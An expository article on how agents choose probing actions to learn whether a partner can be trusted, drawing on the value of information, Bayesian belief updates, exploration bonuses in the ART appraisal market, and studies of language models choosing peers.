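# Choosing Actions That Reveal Whether Another Agent Can Be Trusted

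## Actions that gather information and actions that advance the task

An agent that relies on others, whether a person, a firm or a computer program, seldom knows beforehand how far they will do what it relies on them to do. This quality, trustworthiness, depends on ability as well as intention. For example, a roofer may leave a leak through clumsiness or fraud. A homeowner can hire the roofer for the house immediately, or can first offer the roofer a shed, mainly to learn how the roofer works. Offering the shed is a probe, an action that an agent chooses at least partly because another agent's response will show what that other agent is like.

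Probes use up time, money and sometimes goodwill, and many would give an agent no information it could use. Researchers in decision theory, economics, psychology, robotics and AI have studied how to choose probes well, and most of their answers draw on the same theory of the value of information.

### Acting in order to know

Much of the vocabulary comes from *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994), a study of the video game Tetris that classified players' moves by purpose. A pragmatic action serves mainly to bring the agent closer to its physical goal, while an epistemic action serves mainly to improve the agent's own thinking by saving memory, saving steps of reasoning or lowering the chance of a mistake. Leaving a key in a shoe as a reminder and scouting unfamiliar ground before choosing where to camp are both epistemic actions. Later writers use "epistemic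 action" for any action that improves the information behind a future choice.

In Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall one at a time down a narrow screen, and the player turns them and shifts them sideways to pack them into full rows. Time is short, and every turn or shift moves a piece either nearer to its final position or farther from it. A player who cared only about position would therefore make no unnecessary moves, but real players made many. A piece with four distinct orientations should need one and a half turns on average, because it appears in a random orientation and is about equally likely to end in any of the four. Players turned such pieces more often than that, and occasionally turned them within a tenth of a second, before the whole shape was visible.

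Kirsh and Maglio explain the extra moves as a way to gather information. A new piece enters the screen row by row, and turning it exposes its hidden squares 150 to 300 milliseconds early. Players did this more often when the visible part fitted several shapes and its column didn't help to tell them apart. When the column was enough to identify the shape, they turned the piece no more often than an unambiguous one, although none of them reported noticing that different shapes start in different columns. Turning a piece on the screen takes as little as 100 milliseconds, while turning it mentally takes an estimated 800 to 1,200, based on a pilot test with three players. In the clearest example of a move made for information, players moved the piece to the side wall and back before about 1 per cent of drops, apparently to count columns. Apart from the information it provides, this detour can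 only set the player back. Players made it before long drops, which averaged 19 to 20 squares, compared with 13 to 16 for ordinary drops.

Most moves are harder to classify. A turn towards the final orientation may also help the player to recognise the piece, and Kirsh and Maglio grant that one action can serve both purposes, so it is often difficult to say how much each contributes. In *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011) recorded 173 games by 59 players, most of them at two tournaments, and searched the logs using five definitions of an epistemic move, some strict and some lenient. By every definition such moves were rare among the best players, which contradicts Kirsh and Maglio's claim that experts make more of them. By the two stricter definitions of the wall detour, no player who scored above 100,000 points made it in more than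 2 per cent of turns. That is not far from the 1 per cent that Kirsh and Maglio had counted, so the finding is evidence against the link with expertise, but not against the existence of the detour. Even these counts may be too high. When a piece travels to the wall and returns three columns, the player may have been checking the column, or may have meant to place the piece at the wall and then seen a better spot, and the log is the same in both cases.

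Destefano and colleagues also do not count the early turn as epistemic. They argue that no mental process could replace it, since the hidden squares are not on the screen, and that a sensible plan for placing the piece would begin by exposing them. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but the underlying distinction matters for trust. A player can imagine how a visible piece would look after a turn, but thinking cannot reveal squares that have not yet appeared, just as it cannot reveal whether a stranger is honest.

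In Tetris, the rotate key always has the same effect because, as Kirsh and Maglio point out, the game has no hidden states and no other agents that could change the result. Someone testing a partner has to deal with both, so the same test may produce different results.

### Looking up, rearranging and probing

*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies the distinction to agents built on large language models, which search the web, call software tools and edit files on a user's behalf. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It starts from the premise that an action alone does not reveal its purpose. A shopping agent that opens another product page may be moving towards a purchase or looking for a fact on which the purchase depends, and the record shows a page view in both cases. To tell the two apart, an auditor also needs a record of the pending decision,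 the evidence before and after the action, and the change in evidence that the agent expected.

The same holds between people. A manager who assigns a new colleague a minor report may want the report, may want to see how the colleague handles it, or may well want both, and the colleague cannot tell which from the assignment alone.

Liu and colleagues then separate three ways of improving the evidence for a decision. An agent can acquire existing evidence that it lacks, for example by searching or asking a clarifying question. It can transform evidence it already has into a more usable form, for example by sorting it, redrawing it or breaking down a total. Or it can probe, which means producing a response or a comparison that did not exist before. Their example of a probe comes from ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for simple science tasks. No document there records whether an unknown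 material conducts electricity, so the agent finds out by building a circuit with the material and watching what happens.

Reading reviews from a roofer's old customers would be acquisition, and sorting those reviews by the difficulty of the job would be transformation. Having the roofer repair the shed produces new evidence. The difference between asking and probing can be small, however. Asking a mechanic what an engine noise means is acquisition if the driver wants to know about the noise, but a probe if the driver already knows the cause and wants to learn about the mechanic.

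Reading reviews doesn't affect the roofer, but a probe may offend him, or he may guess what matters to the owner and work more carefully than usual. Liu and colleagues warn that probing another agent may alter the very behaviour the probe should reveal, and that an observer must interpret the result together with the conditions that produced it. Calculations about probing are easiest when the partner responds to a test exactly as to anything else.

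### Types and beliefs

An agent reasoning about a partner needs a way to represent what the partner might be like. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys methods for doing this and calls the agent that does the reasoning the modelling agent. One family of methods starts with a list of types. A type is the hidden trait that determines how the other agent behaves. In calculations, it is a complete rule that assigns a probability to each action the other agent could take next, given everything that has happened so far. The idea of types goes back to game theory in the 1960s.

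In *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026), for example, a simulated agent repeatedly invests money with four partners, each of which may be a cooperator, a reciprocator, an exploiter or a random player. The agent chooses how much of an endowment of 10 to invest. If the partner cooperates, the investment triples and the two split it; if the partner defects, the agent loses what it invested. The agent can only infer a partner's type from responses and payoffs, so each investment is both a way to earn money and a way to learn about the partner.

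The modelling agent's belief is the set of probabilities that it assigns to the possible types. It starts with a prior belief, before any observation, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

P(type | response) = P(response | type) × P(type) ÷ P(response)

In words, a type gains probability to the extent that it predicted the observed response better than the list of types did on average.

Suppose a partner is either reliable or unreliable, with a prior probability of 0.6 of being reliable. The modelling agent can set a small trial task, which a reliable partner passes with probability 0.9 and an unreliable one with probability 0.3. The overall chance of a pass is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. After a pass, the probability that the partner is reliable rises to 0.54 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.82. After a failure, it falls to 0.06 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.18. A failure shifts the belief further because an unreliable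 partner is seven times as likely to fail as a reliable one, while a reliable partner is only three times as likely to pass as an unreliable one.

A probe is diagnostic if different types respond to it differently, and these ratios measure how diagnostic it is. If both types had passed nine times in ten, either result would have left the belief at 0.6. Making a task harder does not by itself make it more diagnostic, because a task that everybody fails is as uninformative as one that everybody passes.

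If the partner's true type, or one sufficiently like it, is on the list, a few observations are often enough to identify it, whereas learning a stranger's behaviour from nothing can take very many. But Bayes' rule only weighs the listed types against each other, and Albrecht and Stone note that it generally cannot show whether any of them is correct. An agent whose list holds only "reliable" and "unreliable" will classify a partner who is reliable on weekdays but not on Saturdays as one or the other, perhaps with great confidence.

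### What an observation is worth

A shift in belief doesn't by itself make an agent better off. *Information Value Theory* (Howard, 1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984) connects belief to benefit by defining the value of information as the expected profit of someone who will have the information before choosing, minus the expected profit of someone who must choose without it. This value is calculated before subtracting the cost of getting the information.

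Liu and colleagues write the resulting rule of choice in general form. Let I stand for the agent's present evidence, I′ for its evidence after an epistemic action e, c(e) for the cost of that action, and V for the expected value of the later decision that the agent will make on the evidence it then has. The agent should choose the e that maximises

E[V(I′) | I, e] − c(e)

where one of the options is to do nothing further and commit now, at no cost and with the evidence unchanged. Liu and colleagues add a caution about the set of options: the rule can rank the epistemic actions on offer, but it cannot supply one that is missing. An agent that can only search will never choose to set a trial, however well it calculates.

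Suppose delegating the task to the partner earns 10 if the partner is reliable and loses 20 if not, while working alone earns 0. At a prior of 0.6, delegating is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so without further evidence the agent works alone. Delegation breaks even when the probability that the partner is reliable is two-thirds. Only a pass raises the agent's belief above that threshold, so the agent would delegate after a pass, which is worth about 4.5, and work alone after a failure. Since the partner passes 66 per cent of the time, the trial raises the expected result from 0 to 3. If running the trial reduces the result by 1, the net gain is 2.

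If the prior is 0.95 and everything else stays the same, the trial still moves the belief, up to 0.98 or down to 0.73. Both are above two-thirds, so the agent delegates whatever the result. Without the trial, it would also have delegated, for an expected payoff of 8.5. The trial's information is therefore worth 0, and running the trial lowers the expected payoff by 1, to 7.5.

| Prior | Result of trial | Chance of result | Belief afterwards | Worth of delegating | Best choice |
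|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | pass | 0.66 | 0.82 | 4.5 | delegate |
| 0.60 | fail | 0.34 | 0.18 | −14.7 | work alone |
| 0.95 | pass | 0.87 | 0.98 | 9.5 | delegate |
| 0.95 | fail | 0.13 | 0.73 | 1.9 | delegate |

So a probe is worthwhile only if the types respond to it differently, some possible result would change the decision, and the expected gain from that change exceeds the probe's cost. For this trial, a result can change the decision only if the prior lies between 0.4 and about 0.93. Below that range the agent would work alone even after a pass, and above it the agent would delegate even after a failure. The trial is worth more than its cost of 1 only when the prior is between about 0.47 and 0.87. Its value before cost is highest, at 4, when the prior is two-thirds, because the agent is then indifferent between delegating and working alone, and any evidence would decide the choice.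 Agents therefore gain most from testing partners about whom they are undecided, and whether they are undecided depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. If a bad partner could lose 200 instead of 20, the break-even prior would rise to about 0.95, and a partner with that prior would be the one to test.

Howard also set an upper limit on the value of any test. He imagined a clairvoyant who reveals the unknown fact with certainty, and compared the clairvoyant to the ideal Carnot engine in thermodynamics, which provides a limit against which to judge real engines. In the delegation example, an agent with a prior of 0.6 would delegate only to partners the clairvoyant declared reliable and would earn 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so no test of this partner is worth more than 6. At a prior of 0.95, the agent would earn 9.5 with the clairvoyant and 8.5 without. The limit is therefore 1, and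 a test that costs 1 could at best break even.

His example shows that the largest uncertainty is not always the one to resolve. A company bids for a contract without knowing its own cost, which may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, or the lowest rival bid, which may lie anywhere between 0 and 2. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own cost would add 1/96 to that profit, and knowing the rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid's range is only twice as wide, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much because the company can then choose to win the contract by bidding just below it. Similarly, a modelling agent may be unsure of many things about a partner, such as speed, taste, honesty or politics, and should probe whatever would change how it deals with the partner.

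Real sources are less reliable than a clairvoyant, which Howard attributed to statistical effects in nature or to "incompetence or mendacity" in the source. Incompetence and mendacity are also the two ways a partner can be untrustworthy. When the evidence about a partner comes from someone else, that person may be incompetent or dishonest too.

Measuring value by expected profit, as in these examples, suits an agent that is indifferent to risk. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that, for other agents, analysts use either the expected increase in utility or the highest price the agent should pay for the information. On a utility scale, a heavy loss can count for more than an equal gain. A person who could not survive a loss of 20 would pay more for the trial than these calculations suggest, or would refuse to delegate even after a pass.

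In an example that Kirsh and Maglio borrow from the economist George Stigler, a shopper keeps visiting camera shops until the expected saving from one more visit equals the cost of the trip. The same rule applies to repeating the partner's trial, provided that the results are independent. After one pass, the belief is 0.82 and a second trial is worth about 1.7 and costs 1, so the agent should run it. After two passes, the belief is 0.93 and a third trial is worth almost nothing. After a first failure, no single further trial could bring the belief back to two-thirds. The best plan is to test once, test again only after a pass, and delegate only after two passes. This plan has an expected result of 2.48, against 2 for a single trial.

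### Information gain

Many systems that choose what to ask or where to look use a simpler measure, information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the type, whether or not any decision changes. Uncertainty is usually measured by Shannon entropy, which is one bit for the toss of a fair coin and zero for a certainty. Howard wrote his paper partly to argue against using this measure for decisions. If a person is as likely to lose all their money on the stock market as to have whale steak for supper, news of either event carries the same amount of information in Shannon's sense, even though only the loss calls for a change of plans.

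The delegation example shows how much a trial's information gain can differ from its value. At a prior of 0.6, the agent's uncertainty about the partner is 0.97 bits. The trial reduces this to 0.68 on average, a gain of 0.29 bits, and has a value of 3. At a prior of 0.4, the gain is almost the same, 0.28 bits, but a pass raises the belief only to two-thirds, where delegating is worth no more than working alone, so the trial's value is 0. At 0.95, the trial yields 0.07 bits and its value is also 0. An agent that considered only information gain would rate the useful trial at 0.6 and the useless one at 0.4 almost equally.

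Information gain is attractive because it requires no knowledge of payoffs, and it works well when the task is itself to identify something. Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *ECHO*, trained a small language model to find a secret number by asking questions about it, and rewarded each question mainly for the share of remaining candidates that the answer ruled out. The trained model found the number in 45.3 per cent of games. A copy that earned the same rewards, but received credit for the total of a whole game instead of for each question, found it in 14.7 per cent. About 39 per cent of the copy's turns eliminated no candidate, compared with 19 per cent of the first model's. Many of those questions would have been good ones earlier in the game, because a question's usefulness depends on what the asker already believes. Nath and colleagues add that it also depends on whether the answer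 would change what the asker does next.

That second consideration hardly matters in their number game, because the only decision is to name the number, and ruling out any candidate helps. The game also excludes deceit, since the model that answers the questions is instructed to tell the truth. Dealing with a partner who may be untrustworthy differs on both counts. The agent rarely needs to know the partner's full character, only whether to delegate, so the best available probe may be one that settles that question and leaves much else unknown.

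### When there is more than one task

If the agent has more tasks ahead, it can use what it learns about the partner in all of them, so a trial that isn't worth running before one task may be worth running before many. Suppose the agent had to decide once, after the trial, whether to hand over ten tasks with the same stakes as the single task considered so far. The trial would then be worth 30 instead of 3, and the loss from running it would still be 1.

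Usually, though, the agent can see how each task turns out before deciding on the next. It then chooses between exploration, taking an action for what it will teach, and exploitation, taking the action that looks best on present evidence. Delegating a real task can itself be exploration. Suppose the first delegated task earns 10 if the partner is reliable and loses 20 if not, so the result reveals the partner's type for certain, and the type never changes. Delegating without a trial was worth −2 for a single task. For two tasks it is worth 4, because the agent expects to lose 2 on the first but has a 0.6 probability of discovering a reliable partner and earning 10 on the second. Starting with the small trial is still better, with an expected value of 7.4 over the two tasks.

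The trial's advantage shrinks as the number of tasks grows. If the agent can run only one trial, then from eight tasks onwards it does slightly better to delegate at once and use the real task as the test. With eight tasks, it gets 40 on average without the trial and 39.8 with it. The trial wrongly turns away one reliable partner in ten, which loses the agent 4.8 on average over eight tasks. Together with the 1 deducted for running the trial, this slightly exceeds the 5.6 that the trial saves on average by keeping the agent from delegating to unreliable partners. Longer or more varied sequences of choices soon become too complex to work out by hand and need their own planning methods.

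All these figures depend on the pass rates staying fixed at 0.9 and 0.3. That assumption is reasonable for a piece of equipment, or for a person who does not know they are being tested. But an unreliable partner who recognises the trial and sees what passing would bring has a reason to behave well until it is over. With a prior of 0.6 and one task at stake, the trial is no longer worth running once unreliable partners pass it 55 per cent of the time.

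## Buying opinions from sellers of unknown reliability

The homeowner could test a single roofer on a shed, but a buyer in a market may face dozens of suppliers and have no way to test them except by buying from them. Each purchase then also helps the buyer judge the supplier, and the buyer has to decide when to leave a satisfactory supplier for an untried one. In *Sequential Decision Making with Untrustworthy Service Providers*, Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2008) developed a method for making this decision for software agents that buy opinions from each other, and tested it against the finalists of an international competition.

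### A market for appraisals

The competition ran on the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed, a simulated market that Fullam, Klos and colleagues designed to compare methods of deciding whom to trust (*A specification of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed*, 2005). Agents appraise paintings. Each client brings one painting and pays 100, regardless of how good the appraisal is. After every round the agents learn the true values, and the testbed divides the next round's clients among them mainly by accuracy, so an agent with half the average error of another attracts about twice as many clients. The agent with the most money at the end wins, and no agent knows in advance when the game will end.

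The paintings come from ten eras, and each agent has a fixed expertise s in each era, from 0.1 (the best) to 1. If an agent spends c on studying a painting, the error of its estimate has a standard deviation of s + 0.5/c, as a fraction of the painting's value. Spending more reduces only the second term, so in an era where s is 1, an agent's typical error exceeds the painting's value no matter how much it spends.

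An agent can improve its estimate by buying opinions from competitors for 10 each and averaging them with its own, giving the most weight to the sources it believes most accurate. But competitors don't reveal their expertise or how much they spend on an opinion, and because they want the same clients, they have a motive to sell bad opinions. An agent can also buy reports on other agents' reputations for 1 each. Teacy and colleagues' agent ignored these reports because the testbed does not define what a reputation score means.

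Better appraisals earn an agent money only by increasing its share of clients in the next round. An agent with few clients pays less for this improvement because it has fewer paintings to appraise. Suppose buying three opinions on every painting would bring an agent one extra client, worth 100. An agent with two clients would pay 60 for those opinions, and an agent with ten would pay 300. A newcomer can therefore afford to try out sellers when an established agent would lose money by doing so.

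### What the buyer believes about a seller

In the delegation example a partner was either reliable or unreliable. A seller in ART can have any degree of accuracy, so its type is a number on a continuous scale. To compare opinions on cheap and expensive paintings, the buyer first turns each opinion into a relative error:

ρ = (opinion − true value) ÷ true value

In the model, a seller's relative errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The seller's type is the precision of that distribution, τ, which is 1 divided by the variance. A seller with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a precision of 4, and one with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a precision of 400.

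The buyer's belief about τ takes the form of a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to τ^(k−1) × e^(−βτ). Two numbers, k and β, describe the whole belief, and its average is k ÷ β. After each opinion, once the buyer knows the true value of the painting, it applies Bayes' rule by changing these two numbers:

k becomes k + ½, and β becomes β + ρ²/2

The value of k grows with the number of opinions, and β grows with the size of the errors. The buyer keeps one pair (k, β) for each seller in each era and needs no other record of the past.

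Teacy and colleagues start every seller at k ≈ 0.0591 and β = 0.000001, which makes its standard deviation equally likely to be above or below 0.46. This deliberately vague belief leaves a good chance that the seller is excellent, which makes a purchase worth considering, and an equally good chance that the seller is poor, so the buyer gives its opinion little weight in the average. The belief then changes quickly. After three opinions with relative errors of 1, 2 and 1, k is about 1.56 and β is 3, so the average precision is 0.52 and the typical error is about 140 per cent of a painting's value. If the three errors had been 0.1 each, the average precision would be about 104 and the typical error about 10 per cent.

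The rule squares each error, so it ignores the error's direction. A seller who overvalues every painting by 30 per cent leaves the buyer with the same belief as a seller who is 30 per cent too high or too low at random. The first seller would be more useful, because a buyer who noticed the pattern could correct for it, but the model has no type for a seller with a consistent bias.

### Counting what a purchase teaches

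Buying from an untried seller affects the buyer's income now and its knowledge later. To weigh the two, Teacy and colleagues write the value of a purchase as a Bellman equation, a formula that defines the value of a choice now in terms of the value of the choices that will follow it. Let S be the set of sellers the agent asks, b its present beliefs, r the immediate reward and b′ its beliefs after it has seen the result:

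Q(S, b) = E[ r + γ V(b′) ]

V(b) = the largest Q(S, b) over all sets S

Q is the value of asking the sellers in S, and V is the value of a given set of beliefs, which equals the value of the best purchase an agent with those beliefs can make. The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) sets how much later rewards count. The expectation averages over the sellers' possible types and the opinions that sellers of those types might give.

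This equation extends the rule that Liu and colleagues wrote for a single later decision to repeated decisions, and the epistemic action now brings its own reward. An agent that follows the equation needs no separate instruction to explore, because a purchase that is likely to uncover an excellent seller leads to beliefs that are worth more on average, which raises Q even when the immediate reward is poor. No other strategy does better on average for an agent with the given starting beliefs.

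Nobody can solve the equation exactly for a market of this size. An opinion can be wrong by any amount, so each purchase can lead to infinitely many possible beliefs, and the agent must choose again from each one. The agent also selects a set of sellers rather than a single seller, and 40 sellers form more than a trillion sets. Sampling a limited number of outcomes at each step reduces the computation, but the amount still multiplies with every further step. Teacy and colleagues calculated that, with 50 samples and 60 competitors, looking even one step ahead would take about three times as long as the competition allowed.

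### A bonus for what a purchase might reveal

Their shortcut leaves out the long chain of later choices. It assumes that a purchase would reveal the sellers' true types, as Howard's clairvoyant would, and calculates how much that knowledge would improve a single choice. The calculation has four steps:

1. The agent draws a possible precision for every seller from its current beliefs, and repeats this to get many possible versions of the market, 50 in the paper's timing tests.
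2. For each version, it works out what each purchase would earn if those precisions were the true ones. The average over all versions is the purchase's ordinary value.
3. It then calculates, for each version, the gain from learning the truth. If the purchase does not currently look best, the gain is the amount by which its true value exceeds the ordinary value of the one that does. If the purchase does look best, the gain is the amount by which its true value falls short of the ordinary value of the second best. If the truth would not change the agent's choice, the gain is zero.
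4. The average gain is the purchase's bonus, known as its expected value of perfect information. The agent adds the bonus to the ordinary value and makes the purchase with the highest total.

Suppose a buyer knows that its regular seller's opinion is worth 6, and that a new seller's opinion is equally likely to be worth 2 or 9. The new seller's average is 5.5, which is below 6, but trying it lets the buyer find out which value is correct. If the value is 9, the buyer gains 3 by switching. If it is 2, the buyer returns to the regular seller and gains nothing. This possible gain adds a bonus of 0.5 × (9 − 6) = 1.5 to the new seller's average. The total is 7, which is more than 6, so the buyer tries the new seller.

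The table adds two more untried sellers, again with equal chances of the two values shown.

| Seller | Possible worth | Average | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| New seller A | 2 or 9 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 7 |
| New seller B | 5.4 or 6.2 | 5.8 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| New seller C | 0 or 5.9 | 2.95 | 0 | 2.95 |

All three new sellers offer the same information gain of one bit, but only A could be much better than the regular seller. Nothing the buyer might learn about C would change its choice.

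A seller that already looks best can also earn a bonus. If the regular seller were equally likely to be worth 3 or 9, rather than certain to be worth 6, and the next best seller averaged 5.8, a buyer who learned that the regular seller was worth only 3 could switch and gain 2.8. The chance of this is one half, so the regular seller's bonus would be 1.4.

The probe is itself a purchase, so the buyer gives up the difference in expected value between it and the purchase that looks best. For seller A, that difference is 6 − 5.5 = 0.5. If a single opinion revealed A's type and the buyer had one more purchase to make, the shortcut would give exactly the right answer. Trying A and then using the better seller is worth 5.5 + 7.5 = 13 on average, compared with 12 for using the regular seller twice. This difference of 1 equals the difference between the totals of 7 and 6.

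To avoid comparing a trillion sets of sellers, the agent first scores each seller individually, including its bonus, and ranks them. It then compares only the top seller, the top two, the top three and so on, and picks the best of these sets. This may miss the best possible set, because the benefit of each extra opinion depends on which others the agent has bought. But there are only as many sets to compare as there are sellers, and in the timing tests the running time grew almost in proportion to the number of other agents.

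### The agent with the bonus and the agent without it

For their main experiment, Teacy and colleagues added 40 sellers to the market that only supplied opinions. Five were good (standard deviation 0.05), 20 were medium (0.5), and 15 were bad (5). The new agent competed with nine finalists from the 2006 and 2007 competitions, including IAM, which had won both. The tenth opponent was a copy of the new agent with the same beliefs and reward calculation, but without the bonus. The researchers ran at least 30 games of 100 rounds each.

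The agent with the bonus finished with more than 1.6 times as much money as any opponent, while an otherwise identical copy without it came second from last. This shows that a good model of the sellers was little use to an agent that placed no value on improving it. The copy bought from whichever sellers looked best so far, and had no reason to try one that looked worse on average but might be excellent.

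The experiment was designed to favour exploration, since finding a good seller was very valuable and only one seller in eight was good. If sellers' errors are independent, a buyer would need to average 100 medium opinions to match the accuracy of one good opinion. At 10 each, those opinions would cost 1,000, while a painting earns only 100. The five good sellers were also more accurate than any normal competitor could be, because even the best expert in the ordinary game has a standard deviation above 0.1.

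Teacy and colleagues therefore also varied the population. They kept 10 bad sellers and 40 good or medium ones, changed how many of the 40 were good, and ran the new agent against only IAM and the copy without the bonus. The new agent did about as well as IAM when good and medium sellers were equally common, and pulled clearly ahead as good sellers became rarer. We would expect this from the reasoning behind the bonus, since a buyer who picks almost anyone will soon find a good seller if half of the 40 are good. Matching IAM is still a point in the new agent's favour, because its method is general, while IAM's starting beliefs and rules of thumb were specific to this competition.

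IAM was a strong opponent. In *The ART of IAM*, Teacy, Huynh and colleagues (2007) report that it won the 2006 final of a contest with 17 entrants, making 28 per cent more profit than the runner-up. The University of Southampton, where its designers worked, reported that it won a later contest, with 25 to 50 agents in each game, by 50 per cent. IAM ranked sellers by estimated accuracy and added them to its list one at a time until another opinion would improve the appraisal by less than 15 per cent. It did not rank a seller higher for being unfamiliar.

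IAM did, however, buy some opinions only to test the seller. When it calculated a probability above 0.6 that a seller had been cheating, it left that seller's opinions out of its appraisals but kept buying them, at 10 each, to confirm the suspicion. Above 0.95, it stopped dealing with the seller altogether. The newer agent's bonus replaces these fixed thresholds with a calculation, under which a suspected seller is worth another purchase only if it might turn out better than the sellers the agent already has.

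Language models given a similar choice behave rather like the copy without the bonus. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model delegate arithmetic questions to one of two peers, which answered correctly 60 and 50 per cent of the time. The model was not given these rates, but before each of 50 rounds it was shown how often it had used each peer and how often that peer had answered correctly. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 were each run 30 times. They typically settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. A standard formula, which adds to each peer's success rate a margin that shrinks as the peer is used more, chose the better peer most of the time.

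Always using the worse peer in this test gives only about five fewer correct answers in 50, and even 25 tries of each peer often fail to show which is better, so a wrong final choice is a minor fault. The models' mistake was to stop exploring after a handful of answers. All three models are also older than the leading models of late 2026. In further experiments by Choi and colleagues with groups of agents, telling the agents to balance exploration against exploitation often worked worse than picking peers at random. Selecting peers by a formula with a bonus for uncertainty improved results substantially.

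Some models acting as buyers did not compare the offers available to them. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market for services, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first proposal they received under some conditions. In the least hasty case reported, GPT-4.1 was hiring a contractor and took the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. Waiting for a second proposal would have counted as acquisition in Liu and colleagues' sense, and would have taken less effort than any probe.

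### From mazes to partners

The method began with agents that had to learn how to act in an unfamiliar environment. *Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) adopted Howard's value of information and derived the gain formula with its two cases. The paper compared this method with a rule that tries each action with a probability equal to the agent's belief that it is the best. That rule ignores how much better the action might be. If the agent had to choose between the regular seller and one newcomer, the rule would try the newcomer equally often whether it was seller A or seller B, since each has an even chance of beating 6, although A could beat it by 3 and B by only 0.2. In the paper's experiments, choosing by the bonus gave the best results throughout.

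A year later, *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999) introduced the sampling procedure that Teacy and colleagues adapted. The agent drew possible versions of its whole environment, solved each one, and averaged the gains. One test was a small maze in which delivering a flag to the goal gave a reward of 1 and stepping on a trap gave −10. After a few visits to the trap, the agents avoided it. They were still uncertain of its exact value, but they knew it was probably bad, and the chance that it was good was too small to justify another visit. A buyer can give up on a seller for the same reason, without proof that the seller is dishonest. As the agent becomes more certain of its estimates, all the bonuses fall towards zero and it stops exploring.

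*Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2003) extended the method to settings with other learning agents, which, unlike a maze, can respond to being explored. In its model, the value of an action has four parts: the immediate reward, what the action teaches about the environment, what it teaches about the other agents' strategies, and how it will change what those agents do later. The last two are new. Because of the fourth, an agent may choose an action to lead its partner toward better joint behavior.

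They tested the model on a game in which two players choose among three actions at the same time and always receive the same payoff. Both earn 10 if they both choose the first action or both choose the third, and 2 if they both choose the second. If one chooses the first and the other the third, both lose 20. Every other combination gives both 0. Players who don't yet know each other's habits risk the penalty when they try for 10.

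With a discount factor of 0.95, pairs of agents that used the bonus settled on one of the two best outcomes in 25 of 30 runs. Three rival methods, built to steer players towards the best outcome, reached it in nearly every run but earned less in total because they incurred so many penalties on the way. When the penalty rose to 100, bonus-using agents that began with good information about the payoffs usually settled for the safe payoff of 2. A better outcome was available, but finding it would have meant heavy penalties. With a discount factor of 0.75, which makes the future count for less, a general learning algorithm called WoLF-PHC earned more than the agents using the bonus.

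These experiments barely tested the fourth part of the model. The agents assumed that their partner would keep choosing each action as often as it had in the past, so they treated its strategy as unaffected by anything they did. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier wrote that workable models of richer strategies still had to be developed. Teacy and colleagues, including Chalkiadakis, left out the fourth part when they applied the method to ART. In their model, a purchase changes the buyer's beliefs about a seller but does not affect the seller.

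### Two errors in opposite directions

The bonus assumes that one purchase reveals a seller's type completely. Dearden and his co-authors describe the result as an upper limit on the value of one act of exploration, and Chalkiadakis and Boutilier concede that a single action in their games falls far short of giving perfect information. One opinion about one painting also falls far short, since a bad seller will sometimes be right by luck.

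Suppose an opinion from seller A looks accurate 70 per cent of the time if A is worth 9, and 40 per cent of the time if A is worth 2. After an accurate-looking opinion, A is worth about 6.45 on average, only slightly more than the regular seller. After a poor one, the buyer goes back to the regular seller. For one later purchase, this information is worth 0.25 rather than 1.5, so A's total should be 5.75. A buyer with only one further purchase to make should therefore not try A, although following the shortcut would lead the buyer to do so.

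The other error comes from looking only one step ahead. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, call an analysis myopic if it assumes only one more test will take place even though many could. Teacy and colleagues' shortcut is similarly myopic because it values a discovery by the improvement it brings to a single choice, although a buyer who finds a good seller can use it again in every later round. With nine later purchases, even the weak evidence about A is worth at least 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, well above the 0.5 it costs to try A.

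The first assumption therefore overstates the value of exploration, and the second understates it. In a game of 100 rounds the errors may partly cancel, which could be one reason such a rough calculation performed so well, but they need not cancel in other settings. A buyer with few purchases left will explore too much, while one with many left may pass over a purchase whose benefit would appear only after several more. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) identifies this very limited view of the information some actions could provide as the method's main weakness.

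Later methods look further ahead. *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* (2005) simulates several steps, using the agent's beliefs to choose which branches to follow, and reports better choices than Dearden's method. In *Scaling POMDPs For Selecting Sellers in E-markets*, Irissappane, Oliehoek and Zhang (2015) plan over beliefs in a market where a buyer can pay to question advisers before buying, so the test is separate from the purchase. A question earns nothing by itself, so a buyer has reason to ask it only if they consider how it will affect their later beliefs. Irissappane, Oliehoek and Zhang's earlier planner could handle about ten sellers and advisers. They reached a hundred by splitting a large market into many small, overlapping ones and combining the recommendations.

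### Sellers who stay the same

The buyer assumes that a seller's type never changes, and looking further ahead does not correct this. Its belief update gives opinions from the first and last rounds equal weight. Suppose a seller's first 100 opinions are each wrong by 5 per cent, and it then spends less and is wrong by 20 per cent. After ten of the worse opinions, the buyer's estimate of the seller's typical error has risen only to about 8 per cent. IAM, the older agent, allowed for such changes. After each round, it added to its beliefs some chance that the seller had changed its spending, so older evidence gradually counted for less. Teacy and colleagues left it to future work to test against opponents that change their behaviour.

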